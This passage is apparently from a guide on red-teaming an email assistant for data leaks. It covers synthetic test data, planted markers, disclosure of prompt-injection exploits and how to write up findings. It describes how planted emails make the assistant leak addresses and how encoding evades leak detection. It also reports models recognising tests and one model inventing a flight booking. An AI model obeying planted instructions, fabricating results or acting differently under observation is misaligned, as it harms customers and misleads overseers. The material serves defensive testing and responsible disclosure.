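| Awkward emails | 40 | Missing order numbers, misspelled names, and customers asking for things they may not have |
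| Emails for attacks | 20 | Harmless messages with a marked gap where a tester can add text |

The last three rows make up the 200 emails. The gap in each attack email is beside the ordinary content, so inserting an attack doesn't remove anything the assistant needs. Leaving a gap also means the stored data contains no attacks, so the firm can share it more freely.

Ten customers write from the ten test accounts. The other fifty appear only in the database and in old messages, and are there to test whether the assistant confuses them with the customer it is writing to. Baek and colleagues similarly left unrelated files and history in their settings, because part of the test was whether the model would choose the right information. They also adjusted the dates in their data to fit each story. The firm should do the same, because an order delivered before it was placed will confuse the assistant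 and the reviewers.

A language model can draft the emails from a description of the fields, and somebody should read all 200 before the test. Customers' replies during an attempt need more care. Baek and colleagues had a language model play the user, and it sometimes made things up. In one run it confirmed a flight reservation that did not exist, which misdirected the rest of the test. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as an assistant. The email firm allows only ten messages in each attempt, so its testers can write the replies themselves or choose them from a prepared list.

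### Planted markers

The firm plants 40 markers in the data to detect leaks automatically. Each marker is a unique random string, so one that appears in the wrong place must have leaked. Thirty are delivery references in customer records, and the other ten are in old emails. A program records which customer each marker belongs to.

Each marker has 16 hexadecimal characters, which are the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. There are 16 choices for each character, so there are 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴ possible strings, or about 18 quintillion. The chance that a given random string of this kind matches one of the 40 markers by accident is

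40 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸,

or about one in 460 quadrillion. Even a large test hardly changes this. Suppose that all 9,000 messages allowed in the test each contained 2,000 random hexadecimal characters, which real emails would not. They would include about 18 million overlapping strings of 16 characters, and the chance of even one accidental match would be about 4 in 100 billion.

This calculation assumes that the markers are random. A language model asked to invent a random string may favour certain patterns, so the firm should use a random-number generator instead.

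A match proves that the text came from the firm's data, but not that anything went wrong. The assistant may give customers their own delivery references, and its internal log will contain markers whenever it looks up a record. The program should therefore search only messages and drafts, and report a marker only if the recipient is not the customer it belongs to.

Exact matching also misses many leaks. An attacker could ask the assistant to write the reference backwards, put spaces between its characters or convert it to Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The assistant could also split a marker between two emails. The program can catch some of these leaks by removing spaces, reversing text, trying common encodings and joining the messages from each attempt. But if the assistant reveals a customer's street without the reference, the program has no marker to find. Searching for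 every invented name, street and telephone number would help, but it would still miss an indirect description such as "she lives a few doors down from the station".

Recognising a paraphrase requires understanding it, so Baek and colleagues used a language model as the judge and had it check the text the assistant had passed to the email tool. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, Seah and colleagues found that one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

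Narrower questions probably explain part of the improvement. For example, Baek and colleagues asked whether any email disclosed an API key, whereas a vaguer test might have asked about "sensitive information". But the tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. The email firm could have a judge sort the messages and its two reviewers check every reported leak and a sample of the messages that passed. The judge should see the outgoing message and the invented records but not the attacker's email, which might contain instructions that the judge would follow.

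Markers may also make the assistant look safer than it is. Baek and colleagues found that models were generally careful with obvious secrets such as passwords but less reliable in subtler contexts. A long random string looks like a secret, so the assistant might withhold it and still reveal the address beside it. Labelling the string as a delivery reference makes this less likely, but the firm should not treat the number of leaked markers as the number of leaks.

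### Names and numbers that belong to nobody

Invented details can accidentally match those of real people. Eastlake and Panitz (1999) addressed part of this problem in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (RFC 2606), an internet standards document that set aside four domain name endings, and three complete domain names for use as examples. They warned that test software "can escape and end up being run" on the live internet. Anthropic's tests, in which an invented company shared its name with a live domain, suggest that the warning still applies.

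*Special-Use Domain Names* (RFC 6761; Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013) specifies how computers should treat these names. A name ending in .invalid must never lead anywhere. A name ending in .test leads nowhere by default, but an organisation can make it work on its own network. The example names behave like any others, and example.com has a working website, so they are a poor choice for an address that must not connect.

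Other organisations reserve numbers in the same way. RFC 5737 sets aside three blocks of internet addresses for documentation. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, reserves telephone numbers for television and radio drama, and North America keeps a small range for fiction. Payment companies publish card numbers that work only in their test systems.

| Detail | Safe choice | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
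| Computers in the staging copy | Names ending in .test | The firm must set up its own network to recognise them |
| A domain that must fail | Names ending in .invalid | Easy to recognise as fake |
| Examples in the written rules | example.com, example.net, example.org | These connect normally |
| Internet addresses in emails | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255 | For text only, not for running computers |
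| British telephone numbers | 020 7946 0000 to 0999, 07700 900000 to 900999 | Use only the listed ranges |
| North American telephone numbers | 555-0100 to 555-0199 after an area code | Other 555 numbers may be in use |
| Payment cards | The payment company's published test numbers | Use them only with that company's test system |
| Passwords and keys | Strings in the right format that no system has ever accepted | Add them to the test list, or their appearance will halt the test |

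A language model may recognise reserved names and conclude that it is in a test. Baek and colleagues used ordinary .com addresses for their invented companies and gave one invented customer a Gmail address. These look more natural but may belong to someone. As a compromise, the email firm could register a few unremarkable domains, give its invented customers addresses there and keep the registrations after the test. The firm's own account names, test-01 to test-10, are an even clearer clue, but the mail server can show the assistant ordinary names and addresses while delivering the messages to the test accounts.

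The sealed mail server is still necessary even when names are chosen carefully, because the assistant may get an address wrong. In a few runs of one of Singapore's tasks, the model guessed email addresses instead of looking them up. It sent six messages to angsana.com instead of angsanacapital.com, and Angsana is also the name of a hotel brand.

The firm has to check that any invented name without a reserved range is not already in use. It should look up companies in business registers and on the web, domains in registration records, and software packages in the public registries that programmers download from. For people, it should check the combination of name and address, since almost any plausible name belongs to somebody. These checks can quickly become outdated, because a stranger can register an unused name the next day. The firm should therefore own any domain the assistant might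 contact, and it can leave software packages out of a mailbox about parcels.

### When the model recognises the test

Synthetic data is often tidier than real data. Invented customers tend to spell their street names correctly and ask for one thing at a time, while real ones make mistakes such as replying to the wrong message or attaching a photograph of the wrong parcel. Tests on tidy data miss failures that messy data would trigger, and the model may also infer from the tidiness that the customers are invented.

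Current models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests (413 did) and which came from ordinary use (333 did). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

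Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model asked the question directly may notice more than one working on an email. They did not measure whether noticing would change how the models act. The ordinary conversations came from public sources and may not resemble what a provider's customers send. The scores also depended on which model produced the ordinary conversations, since some models' writing seemed more test-like than others'.

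A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Some models often mention that they suspect a test and others almost never do, so searching the transcripts for the word "test" will miss some cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then made it behave normally by adjusting its internal activity. The experiment shows that recognition can change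 behaviour, though the model had been trained to respond that way. A firm that rents its model can't make such adjustments. At least one outside evaluator has withheld an assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise its test.

In tests with invented tools, recognising that the setting was artificial sometimes made models more careless. One model in the 2025 exercise used an invented identity in a simulated application for a US social security number, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the follow-up, Baek and colleagues found explicit recognition rarely, and only in a flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open, one model decided that it was in a demonstration, made up the reservation and prepared to add the flights to the calendar. The email assistant might send a stranger's address because it thinks the stranger is imaginary, or protect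 the address more carefully because it thinks someone is watching, so the firm can't assume that its tests will always err in the same direction.

The firm can at least look for obvious clues. Before the test, a tester can show the rented model some staging conversations in a separate session and ask whether they come from a test and why. The reasons in its answers may not be the true ones, but if its answers keep mentioning the identical signature on every email, the firm can change the signatures. To measure recognition as Li and colleagues did, the firm would also need genuine conversations for comparison, which it has been trying to avoid using.

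### Synthetic records made from real ones

A firm can get realistic data quickly by replacing only the names in its customer database, but a customer's orders, dates and town may still identify them. The firm is still handling personal data because it can match the altered records with the originals.

It could also have a program learn the patterns in the real records and generate new ones, but the program may reproduce unusual records almost exactly. If only one customer in a village has ordered a wheelchair ramp, a generated record of a ramp order from that village describes that customer under another name. Britain's data-protection regulator said in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that whether synthetic data is anonymous depends on whether anyone can infer the original personal data from it. In a 2022 study, Theresa Stadler and colleagues tested several generators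 and found that they did not reliably protect unusual records, and that it was hard to predict which records would remain exposed.

Making the generated records less like the originals reduces the risk, but it also loses some of the realism that the originals were used to provide. For a mailbox of 200 emails, the firm would gain little by generating records from the real ones. It can write the data from a list of fields and a few rough figures, such as the typical length of an email and how many customers complain. Pasting real emails into a chatbot and asking for similar ones would be worse than copying the database, because it would give the originals to another company and the results might still include recognisable customers.

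Afterwards, someone who already has access to the live database should search it for each invented combination of name and address. They need to report only whether each one matched, and the firm can then change any that did.

### When a small test on real data is justified

Some questions need real mail, such as whether the assistant copes with the way people actually write, or whether it behaves differently when nothing looks invented. A small test with real mail is reasonable if synthetic data can't answer the question, the sealed tests have gone well and the answer would affect the firm's decision, but not if the firm just wants a more impressive demonstration.

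Consent is hard to get. An employee can volunteer a mailbox, but most of the messages in it come from people who have not consented. Regulators are also often sceptical of consent at work, because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer, so the firm may need a different legal basis for using the data.

Both problems are smaller if the volunteers start with empty mailboxes. Suppose six employees agree to use new accounts for two weeks and write to one another about real work, leaving out customers and anything private. Everyone who writes a message has then agreed to take part. Somebody other than their manager should ask them to take part, and nobody should record who declined. The volunteers should know that the model provider will receive their messages and how long it will keep them.

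These accounts would stay inside the sealed staging copy. The testers could use the volunteers' messages to study ordinary requests, and as genuine conversations for comparison when checking whether the assistant recognises the setting as a test. They should not try to get the assistant to reveal one volunteer's messages to another, because they can try that attack on the invented records without exposing anyone. Volunteers should be able to withdraw at any point and have their messages deleted. The firm should delete the rest as soon as it has its answer.

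## When should a working exploit be withheld, and from whom?

A test transcript may contain a working exploit even if every customer in it is invented. A working exploit is an input or procedure that a reader could use against a live system without further work. The email firm has to decide who receives the exploit, and the answer may differ between the model provider and the public.

Software developers usually rely on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, waits an agreed time and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, runs one of the best-known versions. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), from 2021 until November 2026 the team gave companies 90 days to release a patch and another 30 days for it to reach users.

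### Why this suits language models badly

The software routine assumes that a fix removes the flaw, but a model's tendency to obey planted instructions may never go away completely. The provider can retrain the model or add a filter, but this may only make the attack succeed less often. Suppose an update cuts the success rate of a planted email from 4% to 0.2%. An attacker who sends 1,000 such emails still has about an 86% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent.

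When a company won't issue a patch, Google Project Zero publishes the details and treats the report as an ordinary bug, according to its FAQ (2019, updated 2025). The team says this has made companies assess its reports more carefully. Applying the same rule to language models would mean publishing the attacks that nobody knows how to stop.

One input may also work on several developers' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight coordinate with other organisations in some way, but the study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder therefore has to report to each developer separately. If the finder tells only one, waits for its fix and then publishes, the customers of every other affected developer are exposed.

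Old versions still in use are another difficulty. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet adopted it. If the email firm's provider released a safer model, the firm might delay switching because it would have to test the assistant again. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version of a model and how the finder accessed it, but most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

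An attacker may be able to reuse an attack on a model just by pasting it. This weakens one of Project Zero's arguments for publishing exploit code, which is that the code typically reveals one part of a longer chain and so leaves an attacker with a lot of work to do. The team acknowledges that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little extra work.

Software is becoming more like this too. In November 2026 Project Zero said that assuming no delay between a patch and an exploit was "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", because language models can help attackers work backwards from the patch. That weakens its older argument that published details are hard to use, so its policy now depends more on the claim that attackers will find the flaw anyway.

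### Where the software routine works

Coordinated disclosure works much better for a flaw in the feature's own code or permissions. If the assistant's lookup tool accepts any customer number, the firm can change the tool. The assistant runs on computers the firm rents, so customers don't have to install the fix, and no old copies remain in use unless the firm keeps them. The fix is ordinary code, so checking it doesn't take hundreds of attempts.

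There is an exception if the firm copied the tool from a public template, because other products may then have the same flaw. The template's author needs to hear about it before the firm publishes.

### The case for publishing

Project Zero argues mainly that deadlines make companies act. For more than a decade, its researchers let software companies choose when details of flaws came out. Many fixes took over six months, and some never arrived. By 29 July 2025, after years of fixed deadlines, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public without a patch, and one company was responding 40% faster than before. There is no comparison group, so some of these companies might have improved anyway.

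The strongest reply is that pressure helps only if somebody can respond to it. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects shorter deadlines to make software maintainers "burn out and give up". His objection is about workload, but it applies even more to a flaw that has no complete fix, such as prompt injection. A provider facing a deadline can add a filter sooner, but the underlying flaw will remain.

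Project Zero and Anthropic both argue that attackers can rediscover what researchers find. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happened before language models were used to look for flaws. RAND, a research institute, estimated that outsiders found about 6% of the flaws in a private collection within a year, while Harvard researchers put the figure at 15% to 20% for a set of publicly recorded flaws. Anthropic said in November 2026 that rediscovery was becoming more common. The counterargument is that a flaw does less damage when one attacker finds it than when everyone is given it. This difference matters most for attacks that need no skill, because most people who could use a published prompt would never have written it.

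Project Zero says defenders want more detail about flaws because they usually lack the resources to analyse them as deeply as attackers do. A working exploit lets defenders check whether a patch works and detect attempts to use the exploit. For another company with an email assistant, a real prompt injection would be a useful test case. A finder could share it privately instead of publishing it, but Project Zero generally refuses to do this with third parties because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about who is included.

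One objection to withholding exploits is that other researchers can't replicate the work. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described uncertainty among AI researchers about whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all. Some shared results only with close contacts, which made the research harder to reproduce. This account was based on informal observations by the authors and their colleagues, not a survey. Researchers who withhold an exploit can let an independent reviewer repeat the test from a private copy. That answers most of the objection, although a reviewer they choose may be less sceptical than a stranger.

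### The case for withholding

The traditional view is that publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed needlessly exposes users to attacks. Anthropic took this position in April 2026 over flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and that disclosing their details would be irresponsible. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

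Software companies made a similar case when Project Zero consulted them about shorter deadlines. They warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they also said that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero found before more severe ones, or stop trying.

Another reason to withhold an exploit is that a firm can release it later, but can't take it back once it is published. A firm that is unsure should therefore wait.

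Project Zero replies that withholding an exploit can give people a false sense of secrecy. Attackers may already have it, in which case only defenders are kept from learning about it. Longpre and colleagues note in *FLARE-AI* that people post many jailbreaks on social media, so anyone who wants to withhold one should first check whether it is already public. A delay can also become permanent. A provider that knows the details will never be published has less reason to pay for a fix, and a company that calls every embarrassing result too dangerous to publish can avoid scrutiny altogether.

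### How often do attackers reuse published material?

The measured evidence on the effect of publishing is thin. Project Zero reports no substantial difference in "opportunistic reuse" between flaws it published at the deadline and flaws it published after a patch, but it gives no figures. The comparison also can't show that effect, because Project Zero published the details in both cases.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of the security company Symantec identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public, and found that the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. This suggests that disclosure can attract attackers on a huge scale. But the study doesn't separate the effect of releasing a working exploit from that of only announcing the flaw, and attackers had already shown that these flaws were worth using. More recently,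 ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* described hackers scanning for vulnerable F5 Networks equipment shortly after technical details came out.

All of this concerns conventional software. A prompt is easier to copy than most exploits, so it may be reused more, but it may also stop working when the provider updates its model. The software figures can't show which effect is larger.

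### What organisations have chosen to release

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced that it has reported a flaw before explaining how the flaw works. Within about a week of the report, it publishes the name of the company or project concerned, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. This notice, which Willis calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", is meant to help companies that depend on the product ask for the fix and prepare to install it. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027, without describing how the flaw works.

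An announcement like this could reveal more about a flaw in a language model than about one in conventional software. A reader who learns of a flaw in macOS still has to search an enormous amount of code to find it, but anyone who learns that an email assistant is open to prompt injection can start trying attacks by email. The firm could announce the product and the date without naming the type of flaw.

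The deadlines for publishing details have become shorter. Project Zero announced its new schedule on 13 November 2026 and Anthropic followed three days later:

| Policy for software flaws | Days from report to publication | Wait after a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 | 30 days, if the patch arrived in time |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | None |
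| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | None |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | 90 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days before full technical details |

Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when setting deadlines, because severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. Anthropic gives companies less time for serious flaws. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if the aim is to limit total harm, since a severe flaw can be expected to do more harm than a minor one that attackers are equally likely to find. But it requires someone to judge each flaw's severity, and Project Zero says it now finds too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

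Anthropic's handling of the Mythos findings shows how hard it is to keep to a disclosure schedule with thousands of flaws. These were flaws in software, not ways to manipulate the model, so in principle each could be repaired. Carlini and colleagues described most of them only in general terms, without naming the software. They published fingerprints of the withheld details and promised to reveal those details within 135 days of reporting each flaw. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Its public list first shows a date and a fingerprint for each flaw, then adds the severity once the maintainer has the report, and includes the project's name only when the waiting period ends.

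VulnCheck, a security company, examined the list nearly three weeks after its launch and found 10 flaws that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that were already overdue. The extra time may well protect users, but a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect the finder to extend it. By its own count, Project Zero had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, excluding routine two-week extensions.

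Anthropic also loosened its limits on sharing what Mythos found. It had given around 50 major organisations access to the model through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, on condition that they kept their discoveries confidential. According to Quartz (2026), partners may now share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* attributes the change to criticism that secrecy left smaller organisations exposed. Tech Brew reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements.

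### Bounties and shared reports

Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, often on condition that they stay silent until it agrees to publication. Anthropic (2024) offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards across many subjects. Under the terms of its security bounty, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

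That clause sets no deadline for Anthropic to reply, although researchers must also follow HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. The clause would rule out an announcement like Project Zero's. It could also leave other providers unaware of a flaw they share, but an earlier version of Anthropic's terms on HackerOne expressly allowed researchers to report similar flaws in other services.

The email firm should read such terms before it claims a reward, because it may need to warn its customers. It should also check which terms apply. Anthropic, for example, excludes red teaming of its models from its security policy and takes jailbreak reports at a separate safety address. A safe harbour may also have its own confidentiality conditions.

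Some AI researchers want a single report to reach everyone affected by a flaw. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built *FLARE-AI*, a form that can send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. A finder can also download the report and send it privately. The form accepts any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves an attacker. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal for AI flaw reports, informed this broad scope. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

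Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract attackers, and Project Zero avoids private sharing partly for fear of leaks. Project Zero's caution is convincing for a flaw in one company's code, because nobody else can fix it. But if an attack works on five providers' models, telling only one of them would leave the other four unprotected.

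Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a way to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. The company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies a similar principle to software. When a flaw follows a pattern found in many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before the finding becomes public.

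### Five questions for the email firm

The firm can publish a finding without publishing the exploit. Readers may learn that the assistant obeyed a planted email, what it did and how the firm responded, without seeing the words that caused it. These questions concern only the part that works as an attack:

| Question | How to answer it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can fix it? | Name the owner of each part that would have to change | Those owners get the working exploit at once, in private |
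| Is it fixed? | Repeat the attack on every version still in use, as many times as the rules require | Until it is, others get the exploit only for a specific need |
| Does it work elsewhere? | Ask the provider, and test only systems the firm has permission to attack | Other owners hear before the public does |
| How much skill does it need? | Ask a colleague who missed the test to reproduce it on the staging copy from the written finding | The less skill it takes, the stronger the case for withholding |
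| What would a reader lose without it? | List who wants it and what they would do with it | Readers with a good reason get a copy on agreed terms |

The firm can publish an exploit if the flaw is fixed everywhere and the exploit works on nothing else. It should keep the exploit from the public if it still works somewhere and anyone could use it by pasting it. An unfixed flaw that takes expertise to exploit is harder to judge. A deadline like Project Zero's makes sense in that case, because publication puts pressure on the owner and helps relatively few attackers.

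The firm often won't know whether an attack works elsewhere. If the attack exploits a flaw in the model's behaviour, the firm should assume that it does. The colleague who tests how much skill the attack requires should have an AI tool that the rules permit, because an attacker would have AI tools too.

The head of security should decide whether to withhold an exploit and set a date, perhaps 90 days away, to review the decision. Without a date, a temporary hold can easily become permanent.

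### Finding one: a permission that was too broad

Suppose a planted email caused the leak on the fortieth attempt at question A. The developers discover that the lookup tool can read all 60 customer records, although replying to a customer requires only that customer's record. They change the code to identify the customer from the verified sender before the model reads the email, and to give the model only the matching record.

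The firm owns the tool and can repair it without anyone's help. It updates the live assistant first, then repeats the attack on the repaired staging copy. Even if the planted text works on the model again, the assistant has no other customer's address to reveal. The firm can publish an account of the permission and the repair as soon as the repair passes the retest. It doesn't have to wait another month, because customers have no patch to install.

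The firm should send the wording of the planted email to the model provider and leave it out of the public account. The wording can no longer extract an address from this product, but it might from another company's assistant that has the same permission, and using it would take no skill. Readers lose very little, because a developer can check whether a tool reads too many records without knowing what the email said.

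### Finding two: an instruction the model should have ignored

Suppose a planted email makes the assistant send a message nobody requested in 12 of 300 attempts. The sending tool works as intended, and the assistant needs its permission to send mail. The fault is that the model sometimes treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

The firm can require a clerk to approve each message, which stops the attack from sending mail by itself, but only the provider can change the model. The firm should immediately send the provider the full transcript, the model version and the success rate, using whichever address accepts reports about model behaviour. If the provider doesn't reply, the firm can ask an independent coordinator for help. Anthropic aims to do this when it reports a software flaw and gets no response for 15 days.

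Nobody has fixed the flaw yet, it may affect other models, and a stranger could use the email by pasting it. All three are reasons to withhold the text from the public. The firm can still publish the success rate, the harm that could follow and its decision to require approval. Withholding the text would deprive other developers of a ready-made test case, so the firm could share the email with a developer of a similar product who agrees to keep it private and test it only on a sealed copy of that product.

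Suppose the provider then releases a new model, and the attack succeeds once in another 300 attempts. The firm should tell the provider that the flaw remains and keep the attack's wording private, even if the provider considers the matter closed. It can publish its retest result on the planned date. If the wording has appeared on a public forum by then, withholding it protects hardly anyone. The firm should then warn the provider and offer the test case more freely to developers who need to check their own assistants.

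## How should findings be recorded so that they inform without serving as attacks?

Customers want to know whether the email assistant leaked an address, and the developers who repair it need to know how the leak happened. Neither group has to read the planted email that caused the leak. But somebody must keep that email, because the firm needs it to check the repair. If the firm puts everything in one document, everyone who reads the findings also gets the attack.

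According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a public summary and the evidence behind it don't need the same access rules. The email firm could keep three versions of each finding:

| Version | What it holds | Who may open it | When the firm deletes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public summary | The type of flaw, the harm, the repair, the number of attempts and what testers did not try | Anyone | Never, though the firm adds dated corrections |
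| Restricted report | The cause, the configuration, the order of events, the severity and the retest, with an item number in place of the attack text | The reviewers, the heads of product and security, and whoever has to make the repair | One year after the repair |
| Sealed store | Exact inputs and full transcripts | The reviewers and the head of security, plus the testers until the final report | Transcripts 30 days after a successful retest, attack emails after a dated review |

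If the model provider needs the exact email, the head of security should send it as a separate encrypted file, so that anyone at the provider who forwards the restricted report doesn't forward the attack with it.

Under the 30-day deletion rule, transcripts of a flaw that never passes a retest would stay in the store forever, so the store also needs a review date.

METR (2026) sorts its own material into four levels, from least to most sensitive: published data, unpublished results from public models, output from private models, and sensitive business information such as training methods or internal incidents. It classifies API keys under the same scheme, according to which models they open. This is a useful precaution, because a thief with a key could get sensitive material without stealing the file that holds it. Attackers stole one of METR's keys in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*,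 but it opened only public models, and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### One leak, written up three ways

Take the leak on the fortieth attempt at question A, which the testers find on 12 January 2027. The firm switches off the live assistant's access to customer records that day and restores it on 14 January with a corrected lookup tool. It leaves the staging copy alone until the tests of questions B and C finish on 22 January, then repairs and retests it. The public summary could read:

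> An email from an outsider could make the firm's assistant put one customer's address into a reply to another. Testers found this on 12 January 2027, in a sealed copy of the assistant that held only invented customer records. The email worked once in 40 attempts, and they then stopped. The assistant's lookup tool could read every customer's record, although it needed only one. The firm turned off the live assistant's access to records that day and restored it on 14 January with a corrected tool. It searched the live logs and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. From 25 to 27 January, testers sent the same email to the corrected copy 300 times and tried 60 new wordings. No address leaked. They did not try languages other than English or attacks spread over several conversations, and they did not attack the live assistant. The firm is withholding the email because it may work on other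 companies' products.

The restricted report has more about the cause and nothing that a reader could paste:

| Entry | Restricted report, item A-040 |
| --- | --- |
| System | Staging copy, with the model version, instructions, filters, tools and settings in the appendix to the rules. Memory wiped before the attempt. |
| Expected | The assistant uses only the record of the customer it is answering. |
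| Observed | After reading item A-040, the assistant called the lookup tool twice, the second time for a customer who had not written. It put that customer's address into a draft. |
| Cause | The tool accepted any customer number that the model supplied. |
| Severity | High. An outsider needs only the firm's email address, though a clerk might notice the error before sending the draft. |
| Reviewers | Both read the log separately and agreed that it showed a leak. |
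| Repair | The code identifies the customer from the verified sender and gives the model only that record. |
| Test of the tool | Request each of the other 59 records on behalf of each of the 60 customers. All 3,540 requests must fail. |
| Test of the assistant | Run item A-040 300 times on the repaired staging copy. |
| Still open | The model may still obey the email. The firm told the provider on 12 January. |

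The sealed store needs an index, and the index should contain no attack text either, because people will consult it far more often than they open the files:

| Entry | Sealed store, index card for item A-040 |
| --- | --- |
| Contents | One planted email of 84 words, the transcript of attempt 40 and the transcripts of the retest |
| Lock | Opens only with two keys, one held by the head of security and one by a reviewer |
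| Copies | One, sent to the model provider on 12 January 2027 |
| Openings | The date, the person and the reason, every time |
| Deletion | Transcripts on 26 February 2027. Review of the email on 13 April 2027. |

The test of the tool is probably the most useful part of the restricted report. It checks every pair of customers, runs in seconds without a language model, and contains no attack, so the firm could publish it. There is no such test for a flaw in the model itself, so the developers would have to work with the attack text.

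A screenshot of the leaked address would be a poor substitute for any of this because, according to the essay, it may omit earlier messages, previous retries or the model version.

### Describing the flaw and cutting the transcript

The simplest way to keep an attack out of a document is to describe the type of flaw and leave out the input. This works well for item A-040, where the fault was in the tool, but badly when the fault is in the model. "The model sometimes obeys instructions in emails" is true of many products and too vague for anyone to fix the problem. If the firm adds which sender the email imitated and where the instruction appeared, those details help a developer and an attacker about equally.

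A transcript with the attack cut out shows the order of events, which a description may lose. But the attack text tends to appear in more than one place. The assistant may quote it in a reply or copy part of it into a tool call, and the log may hold another copy. The editor must therefore search the whole file for fragments, including translated and encoded ones. A black box drawn over text in a PDF often leaves the text underneath, where anyone can copy it. At each cut, the editor should note what kind of material was removed and how much, so that readers know what is missing.

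Removing names from a report may not hide what they referred to. In its July account of its models' break-ins, Anthropic did not name the malicious package that one model had published. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, reports that an outsider called Boyd identified it anyway, apparently in early August, with the help of AI. Hakan then checked the identification against public records. Download statistics showed 19 downloads through the standard installer on the day in question, while Anthropic had counted 15 systems. The registry's change log showed that the package was quarantined within 18 minutes of publication, while Anthropic had given a figure of about an hour. These figures differ, and may measure different things, but they were close enough to support the guess.

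No harm seems to have come of this, since the registry had removed the package long before, but it shows that a harmless-looking number can work as a search term. For the email firm, the danger is that its own summary, the provider's release notes and a developer's blog post each reveal a different part of the attack. One person should read all three together before the firm publishes. That person can also try to rebuild the attack from the cut transcript, using an AI tool that the rules permit.

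### Sharing the attack itself

Some people need the real input. It can be shared with them through a gated repository, where the owner decides who may download files. Hugging Face, for example, lets a dataset's owner require users to share contact details and agree to conditions before they get access. The owner can also attach a licence that forbids reposting the data or using it against live systems. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from 2023, comes with a request not to post its questions online.

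Neither the gate nor the licence controls a copy once somebody has downloaded it. The licence binds only people who accepted it, and a small firm is unlikely to sue a stranger abroad. The gate still records who took a copy, which narrows the search after a leak and probably makes people more careful. The firm hardly needs a repository for one 84-word email. It can send the file to the two or three developers who ask, under a short written agreement.

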